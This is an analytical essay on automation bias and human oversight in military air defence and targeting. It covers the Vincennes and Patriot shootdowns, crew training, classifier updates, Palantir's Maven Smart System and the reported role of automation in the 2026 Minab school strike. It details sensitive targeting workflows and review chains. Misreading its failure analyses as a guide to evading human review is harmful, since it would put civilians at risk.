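Later accounts disagree about whether Aegis misidentified the aircraft. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written as the findings leaked, opens with the question of how the system could have mistaken an airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis correctly identified it as civilian. The inquiry supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry's report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis's measurements were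 accurate, but the crew assigned the aircraft's identity. An operator entered the track as "unknown-assumed enemy", and another crew member later typed "F-14" onto the large display.

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that an operator attributed to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and queried it from a separate panel. That panel picked up replies from a fixed area that did not move with the track. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew on and the panel kept receiving replies from around the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II code and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship. The main Aegis computers never linked the code to the track. Crowe's statement that Aegis performed as designed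 is fair, but the design let an operator see a reply without showing where it came from.

### What the displays made hard to see

The captain and his senior advisers worked from four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. They had to read the altitude from a smaller display at their own consoles, and read it twice to learn whether the aircraft was climbing. In the last minute or so, the aircraft's range fell from 16 to 10 nautical miles while its altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet. Fogarty thought that the sailor who reported a descent might have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or might have confused the two numbers himself. With altitude in thousands of feet, both figures lay between 10 and 16, so they would have been easy to confuse.

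The large screen also showed the air corridor as a single line, slightly west of its true centre, and did not show that the corridor extended 10 miles to either side. The captain, Will Rogers, believed that airliners flew exactly along the middle, so an aircraft 3 miles to one side looked suspicious to him.

The track numbers were another possible source of error. The ship first reported the airliner to other units as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. Two minutes before the missile launch, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks on the data link as a cause, but anyone who remembered the old number could have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

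### What the crew expected

Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the preceding month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. These figures reflect crews' experience of challenging aircraft. They are a poor measure of overall traffic, which included more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, because ships challenge the aircraft they already suspect.

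Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports that the aircraft was descending. The sailor who made them may have unconsciously interpreted new data to fit an attack once he was sure he was tracking an F-14. The captain's main adviser on air defence then passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

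The airliner did not reply to warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was a threat. The Vincennes broadcast nine, by Fogarty's count, but they identified the aircraft by its course, speed or position and did not give the transponder code that would have told the pilot the message was for him. The pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. The ship's identification supervisor also checked a timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

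On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members recalled judging the track to be a civilian flight, and their captain considered it no threat. Unlike the Sides, the Vincennes was in a gunfight, and the aircraft was flying towards it. One of the Vincennes's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment onto the control room floor.

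Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single correction would have changed the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft would still have been flying towards a ship under attack. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter, which suggests he was still open to contrary information. The ship's tapes can't settle the question, because Aegis did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers called up on their consoles.

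False beliefs about the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. Crowe first told the public that it had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

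### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is more likely to misclassify what it detects. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for operators to manage each step, and the Army had left the 1991 Gulf War very confident in the system.

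Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew queried the jet's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

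The board of inquiry found that the classification rules were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although tighter rules could have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted transponder mode had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A second, unencrypted mode might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

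*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The transponder failure does not explain why the remaining safeguards were so weak.

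### The shootdown after the safeguard

Commanders wanted a second look before another Patriot fired, so they ordered units to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that nobody had deliberately targeted, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

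The standby order failed as a safeguard because it added a human action to control the launcher without requiring anyone to check the track. A useful check would have required someone to confirm that the track was a missile and that the battery should engage it. The order also gave the word "ready" two meanings, depending on a mode that the person giving the order could not be sure of.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. That prevented further accidents. Hawley notes that it was often impractical against ballistic missiles because crews had too little time to get permission, but Iraq happened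 to fire no more of them.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 per cent, which matches Hawley's count of two in 11. Two aircraft in the 41,000 sorties flown in the first month is about one in 20,000. A commander judging what happens when the crew fires needs the rate per engagement, though a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery would want the rate per sortie.

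### Two opposite errors

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. According to SpaceNews, its published summary concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. This is reasonable for the Tornado, where a more sceptical crew might have waited. But a general rule to trust the machine less would have been bad advice on the Vincennes, where crew members misreported the altitude that the console displayed correctly.

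Trusting the ship's equipment more would not have been safe in this case either, because it also produced the misleading Mode II reply. The crew needed to know which outputs were reliable and where each had come from. They could check the altitude at a glance, but to test the Mode II reply they had to know that the panel did not follow the selected track.

The two crews who believed they were under direct attack each faced an approaching aircraft, had little time and had received no answer to a query. Both took the lack of an answer as evidence of hostility. But an aircraft may also fail to answer because its transponder is broken or its radio is unmonitored, and neither crew had a quick way to find out whether this was the reason.

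Neither system used modern machine learning. Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules by hand, so the British board could examine them and identify the fault. With a learned classifier, investigators would have no single rule to inspect and would have to infer the cause from many test cases. The human problems apply more directly to machine-learning systems, including the effect of expectations, losing track of a signal's origin and confusion over modes. The overly broad missile criteria also have a close parallel in a classifier trained on data from many places but not the one where a unit uses it.

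### Why monitoring wears down skill

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The remaining cases tend to be unusual and to demand the most skill, but operators who spend their time watching the automation get little practice at the task itself. A more reliable system gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

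People also find it hard to stay attentive during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task he based on wartime radar work. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An air-defence operator's work is more varied, but the event she is waiting for may be far rarer.

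The Iraq war gives a rough idea of how rarely Patriot operators face real attacks. The U.S. Army counted 54 American and coalition Patriot batteries in the theatre, and Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days. If each attack had involved only one battery, a battery would have faced one every 180 days on average. Several batteries may have tracked the same attack, and those near likely targets saw more, but few operators could have learned from experience to tell a real attack from a false one. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

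Hawley lists further effects of moving operators from control to supervision. They become slower to notice problems and slower to take over, because they first have to work out what has been happening. Long periods without trouble also make routine checks seem unnecessary. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

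Hawley's account carries weight because he predicted the problem 11 years before the accidents and knew the system well. But it is a personal account by someone whose warning the Army had ignored, and it includes no measurements of operators' vigilance. He concedes that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

There is some separate evidence that skills had declined. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Automation did not necessarily cause this. The officers may have stopped practising one part of their job because the Army prioritised another, in which case changing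 the exercises would help even if the software stayed the same.

### How the Army and Navy organised the work

Patriot and Aegis can both find, track and identify aircraft, and both have a setting in which they fire without further human action. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army organised its Patriot crews to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy organised its Aegis crews to favour human decisions.

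Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Training consisted largely of what Army investigators called "rote drills", and crews counted as ready once they could complete the procedures. Hawley adds that the Army had cut training time and crew experience levels after the 1991 war, and that its personnel system reassigned operators before they became fully proficient.

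On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, even when automatic functions are running. They can separately switch on functions for querying transponders, assigning identities, removing clutter and engaging targets, so a crew can automate the routine work and still decide whether to fire. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement.

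The evidence for a sceptical Navy culture is weaker than the comparison suggests. Kahn and colleagues take much of it from a 1991 training manual, which appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster and may reflect lessons from it. The manual warns that identification equipment can fail, but it also instructs crews that, if time is short and they get no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Such caution about the equipment would not have protected Flight 655, because crews were still told to treat silence as hostile.

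Navy certification also had gaps. The Vincennes held the highest readiness ratings, and Captain Rogers had certified all his officers, but the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the formal qualification for that post. Rogers had also rearranged the control room for the Persian Gulf, giving the main air-defence responsibility to a more experienced officer beside him, who then also had to run a radio circuit. This left the coordinator as little more than a console operator and removed a second check on reports from the rest of the team. The ship had deployed at five days' notice and missed two exercises designed for the region.

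These accidents show that adding qualified people provides little protection if everyone accepts the same report. They cannot show which service had the safer arrangement, because they happened 15 years apart and nobody has published the number of comparable decisions each service made. Hawley's preferred model is the "high-reliability organisation", such as an air traffic control centre or an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where people keep looking for small signs of trouble. He did not think Patriot units met that standard in 2017, and he warned that groups that meet it often end up at odds with the larger organisation around them.

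### Training for a learning system

Practice needs to include wrong advice and missing alerts. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested wrong advice with 24 people running a simulated process plant. Some met wrong recommendations during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's recommendations more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following wrong ones. The Australian trainees who were warned about false labels but had no practice with them seem to have gained nothing from the correct labels. The plant study was small and civilian, and it tested only wrong recommendations, so it does not support any particular way of training people to notice a missing alert.

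Ordinary practice will rarely contain enough classifier failures for trainees to learn from. If a fault appears once in 500 tracks, about two in three trainees will never see it in a session of 200 tracks. Trainers can insert the fault ten times in that session, but trainees who then expect a 5 per cent failure rate may reject too much good advice in the field. A final stage with realistic failure rates, and an instructor who explains the difference, should reduce that risk. The best number of inserted failures for military operators has not been tested.

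Fogarty similarly recommended Navy exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would then have to practise holding fire as well as shooting, which they cannot do in a drill where every target is a threat.

Operators also need to learn the conditions in which their own system fails. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, which covered generic threats but gave little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The British board counted this as a contributory factor. According to Hawley, the Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. He does not report any measurement of whether crews now catch more errors, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when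 events departed from the script.

Civil aviation offers the clearest evidence on which manual skills fade when people rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that air-defence operators should practise building the air picture themselves with the classifier turned off, because practising the firing sequence alone would not exercise the mental skills that are more likely to fade.

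The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how such a handover can go wrong. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. Investigators and later analysts blamed a confusing flood of warnings as well as the pilots' lack of practice, so the accident cannot be attributed to skill decay alone. Time also limits manual fallback against ballistic missiles. If a crew cannot do the work in time, its fallback has to be another battery or a rule that commanders set beforehand about whether to hold fire.

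### Retraining after an update

An update can make a classifier more accurate and still leave its users worse off. Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People learn when to rely on a system, and an update that introduces errors in new places makes that knowledge out of date. They measured the compatibility of two versions as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

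Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 tracks correctly and the new one 930. If the new version gets 860 of the original 900 right, its compatibility with the old one is about 96 per cent. It has corrected 70 old mistakes but made 40 new ones on tracks where the operators had learned to trust the label. In experiments with civilian participants, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate but incompatible update could make the person and the software together perform worse.

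Before an update reaches a unit, its developers could give the crew those 40 cases to practise on. This would show operators where their old habits had become dangerous and would take far less time than repeating the whole course. The exercise depends on test tracks that resemble the ones the unit will meet.

Boeing added software to the 737 Max's flight controls and did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and American accident investigators found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Tesla drivers have received new versions of driver-assistance software with written notes that they could ignore. These cases strongly support telling users what has changed, but they do not show how much retraining is enough.

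The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, records that one formal test of new Patriot software with the system's users began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second round of regression tests, which check whether changes have broken something that used to work. A schedule of that length suits software that changes every few years. If developers retrain a classifier every month, armed forces will have to shorten the test, limit the updates or accept that crews are using a version nobody has tested with them.

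### Learning together

Most training assumes that the person learns and the system stays the same between updates. *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch et al., 2019) describes co-learning, in which both adapt to each other as they work. An operator might correct a label and explain why, and the software would adjust and show her what it had changed. She would learn where the software was weak, and it would learn facts about the area that were missing from its training data.

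Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design Patterns for Human-AI Co-learning*, tried out such exchanges in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A researcher secretly controlled the artificial partner, so the study could show how people respond to a partner that appears to learn, but not whether real software would learn the right things.

Learning from operators' corrections is a serious risk in air defence because the corrections can be wrong. If Aegis had learned from its crew in July 1988, the crew of the Vincennes would have taught it that a climbing Airbus with transponder code 6760 was an F-14. Crews also get incomplete feedback. They may never find out what a distant track was, and if they destroy the object, their own report may be the only evidence of what they hit. It would be safer to store corrections, have someone with an independent source check them, and use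 only the confirmed ones in a later, tested update. The software would adapt more slowly, but every battery would be using a version that someone had examined.

### Humans as handlers

A 2026 proposal called "humans as handlers" models the use of military AI on work with animals. A dog handler can't explain how the dog detects explosives and doesn't need to. She knows from long practice what its behaviour means, when it is tired and which conditions confuse it, and she remains responsible for how she acts on its alerts. Armed forces commonly certify a handler and dog as a pair, so a new pair must qualify again. For software, this approach would replace a general course on AI with long practice on one system and a joint test of the crew and the software version it uses.

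This fits several lessons from Patriot. It treats the system as useful but fallible, and it requires users to have experience with that system.

A dog handler's knowledge is useful only because a dog changes slowly and shows signs of doubt that a person can learn to read. A classifier can change overnight, and it may give an unfamiliar object the same high score as a familiar one. A crew may therefore learn very little about the next failure from months of good experience. Copies of the same software also share the same faults, whereas two dogs will often make different mistakes, so a second battery running the same version would add little protection. Certifying the crew and classifier together again after each update would partly address these problems, but it would take considerable crew time and would not help with objects new to both.

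As on the Vincennes, expecting a threat can lead dog handlers to report one that is not there. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011), 18 teams searched rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers had been told that paper markers showed where a scent was in some of the rooms. They reported alerts in most of the searches, especially at the marked places. The researchers could not tell whether the dogs had responded to their handlers' cues or the handlers had reported alerts that did not happen. A joint certification would need to include searches like these, in which the handler has good reason to expect a threat but there is nothing to find.

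## Target recommendations in command systems

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries each had to judge one aircraft within minutes. A headquarters planning an air campaign may have days, but it has to judge hundreds or thousands of targets. Many are buildings, whose use can change while their database entries stay the same. The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir.

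The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the wider Maven programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images, from the Smart System, the platform on which staff see those models' results beside other intelligence. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

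### From data feed to strike order

Maven puts feeds that used to be in separate systems onto one map. They include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. The version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), cited by CSIS.

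Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but someone still had to find out who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

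The user can select a detected object as a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow and could introduce copying errors. Someone also handled the record at each transfer, though nobody has published evidence on whether they caught mistakes.

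Some steps after approval can run without further human action. Janes, a defence publisher, reports from conversations with Palantir in May 2026 that the software can connect sensor to weapon once a person approves the target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link. A unit that works this way must finish all its checks before the soldier approves the target.

Buildings can also enter Maven from intelligence agencies' databases, which list sites with their location and function. Planners load candidates from these databases into the software, so Maven can rank a site highly even though no model has recognised anything in an image. The ranking can then be no more reliable than the database entry. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose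 the weapons.

### What language models added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. He said they can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. An analyst might ask in plain English which sites near a port have become busier this month, and get an answer without searching the detections herself. But a summary also puts another step between her and the original reports, and if it leaves out a report's date, she may mistake an old claim for a current one.

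Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran war differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck about that many targets that day, so someone may have confused the two numbers.

The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, and CSIS could not determine which model would replace it in Maven. Even a more accurate replacement could worsen decisions at first, as Bansal and colleagues found with incompatible updates.

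### What the speed figures count

Published figures for Maven's speed measure different things, and writers often conflate them. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, for example, reports recommendations for hundreds of targets in the first 24 hours, while CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the same period. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises, had a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, according to Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University. That figure includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one.

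| What the figure counts | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| Targets recommended in those 24 hours | Hundreds | International Business Times |
| Targets suggested on the first day | Roughly 1,000 | The Decoder |
| Targeting decisions an hour | 1,000, as a goal | The 18th Airborne Corps, in Probasco's study |
| Gain in targeting speed | Tenfold from image recognition, then fivefold from language models | An unnamed official, in Manson's book |
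| Strikes a day, compared with earlier operations | More than twice as many | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer |
| Staff in a targeting cell with the same performance | About 20, instead of more than 2,000 | An assessment of the corps's exercises, quoted by CSIS |

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies about 100 a day earlier. Another fivefold gain would mean 5,000 a day. Sankar's figure of "more than twice" is much smaller and presumably uses a different baseline. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, so it is a poor measure of the software. None of these figures shows how many of the targets the database or the model had identified correctly.

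The hourly goal and the staffing figure can be combined into a rough time budget. If 20 people share 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation gets

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. This is only an illustration, because it joins two separately reported figures. No source says that 20 people have ever handled 1,000 recommendations in an hour. The calculation leaves out people beyond the targeting cell, checks done on earlier days, and recommendations that staff can dismiss at a glance. It also assumes that all 20 do nothing but review, and that one person's look is enough. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine every recommendation, they would have 24 seconds apiece.

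If the same 1,000 recommendations were spread over a full day, with 20 people always on duty, each would get almost 29 minutes, enough time to open a recent image and telephone someone. Centcom has not published how many people reviewed the targets in the Iran war or for how long, so there is no basis for claiming that officers had either 72 seconds or half an hour per target.

### The case for freeing people to judge

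Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, argues that such software gives analysts time to think. He said in March 2026 that before it existed, they spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The amount of imagery supports his point. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and if software doesn't search such footage, nobody will.

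Centcom commander Admiral Brad Cooper has made a similar argument about the use of AI in the Iran war. According to The New Indian Express, he said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

Whether people gain time for judgement depends on how many of them remain. Going by Cukor's percentages, 2,000 people who spend 3 per cent of their time on analysis do roughly the work of 60 full-time analysts. If software took over all the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, a cell of 20 could give each target at most a third as much human analysis as before. A staff of 200, a tenth of the original, could give each target more than three times as much.

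Cukor was speaking loosely about intelligence work, and many of the 2,000 will have had other duties, so the real numbers could be quite different. But the example shows that a headquarters can use the time it saves for closer checking, more targets or staff cuts, and that time used for one is not available for the others. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing and includes no comparison of error rates.

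### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Its findings have become public mainly through officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's report in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials said that the missiles were two American Tomahawks and that the strike was a mistake. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

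The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, it was physically separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show that the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had a website and a local business listing. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's database still labelled the building a military target.

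At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded remarks about them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Anyone who later looked up the site in that database would have found the old label without the remarks.

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had added hundreds of new locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, though it was unclear whether the school was among them. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing proposed lists took staff hours in past conflicts and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The Minab site went into Maven with its old label and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

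Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. This looks like an error of omission. If Maven had no function for checking the age of intelligence, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was current. But staff who believed it had such a check would have seen the same screen whether the check had found no fault or did not exist.

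Staff cuts had reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it, so the team did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine, although the rules did not require them. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that one person familiar with the strike said the building had been on an approved list as a factory, while another spoke of an arms depot in the same area. Both descriptions differ from later accounts of a naval facility, perhaps because people outside the inquiry had only part of the file. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify intelligence that was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If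 so, some leaders knew that old data was a general problem, even if nobody knew that this entry was wrong.

People also disagree about the part AI played. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed ordinary human error. Bloomberg's sources later named overreliance on AI among several causes. Both accounts can be right. The false label was years older than the war, and reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody questioned it. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed until the Pentagon publishes the inquiry. The officials may also have had reasons to stress software or staff cuts over their own decisions.

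A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in the software. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that staff who use such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about its obligations, but a contract that users never read does not correct their beliefs about the software.

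After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. Neither the company nor the Pentagon has published how many bad entries the tools miss or how many good ones they flag. The tools could have caught the Minab error only if they had compared old and new images or searched a source outside the main database.

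### Why several reviews can amount to one

A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the Minab site's military label stayed high as the target moved through these stages. How much protection multiple reviews provide depends on whether the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

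Suppose five reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a wrong target. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

(1 − 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.03.

Now suppose they all read the same database entry. In 40 per cent of wrong cases nothing in the entry reveals the mistake, so nobody can catch it. In the other 60 per cent there is a clue, and each reviewer has a five in six chance of spotting it. Each reviewer alone still catches half of the wrong targets, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. But the probability that all five miss one is now

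0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40.

If ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of catching each error, five independent reviewers would let through an average of 0.3 wrong targets, while five who all read the same entry would let through four. A sixth reader of that entry would make almost no difference. A reviewer who ignored the entry and examined a new image, with the same chance of catching each error, would reduce the number let through from four to two.

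These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The Minab reviewers may also have had information beyond the database, since an imagery specialist can request new images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested a detailed comparison of satellite images. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

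Approvals can depend on each other even when reviewers have different evidence. A lawyer who sees that an analyst and an imagery specialist have signed may assume that they confirmed the building's function, and examine only the expected harm to people nearby. This is sensible if they checked the function themselves, but if they accepted it from the database, all three reviewers could approve the target without anyone checking what the building is used for. Asking each reviewer to record the evidence they examined, as well as their decision, would let the lawyer see whether the function had been checked.

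### Showing where information came from

Data provenance is where a piece of information came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. Platforms that combine many sources tend to hide it, because a site on the map looks the same whether its label is based on yesterday's drone video or a ten-year-old report. A display for the Minab site could have included a card like this one. Some of its details are invented because the Pentagon has not released the entry.

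- Function: Revolutionary Guard naval facility.
- Basis: satellite images from before 2013.
- Last check of the building's use: none on record since then.
- Newest image: this month, not compared with older ones.
- Not searched: analysts' remarks held outside the main database.

The card needs separate dates for the image, the judgement about it and the latest edit to the record. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a town's name in 2025, a single "last updated" field would make the old judgement look recent.

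Staff who expected an automatic warning would have seen from such a card that nobody had checked the building's use for years. Planners could also have sorted the target list by the age of the evidence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets rested on evidence more than five years old, and comparing an old image with a new one took 30 minutes. Checking all 300 would take 150 hours, or seven and a half hours each for 20 analysts. An army with days to prepare could do that, and the pictures of Minab would have shown the painted walls and play markings. Planners with less time could start with buildings in towns, because their use is more likely to change than that of a missile silo.

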